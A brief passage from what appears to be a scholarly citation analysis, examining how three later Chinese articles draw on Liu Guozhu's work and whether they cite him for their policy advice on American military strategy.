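Of the three later articles, only Zhang and Xiao's discusses Liu Guozhu's argument at any length. Qiu's article and Liu Shengxiang and Li's each use Liu Guozhu's work in a single footnote. All three contain advice for China, but none cites Liu Guozhu for it. Liu Shengxiang and Li, for example, urge China to watch American military strategy closely and prepare for its effects. Liu Guozhu's 2024 article on Chinese innovation is more likely to contain recommendations. It is Liu Guozhu's latest known publication, though Liu may well have written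 or commented on AI since then.
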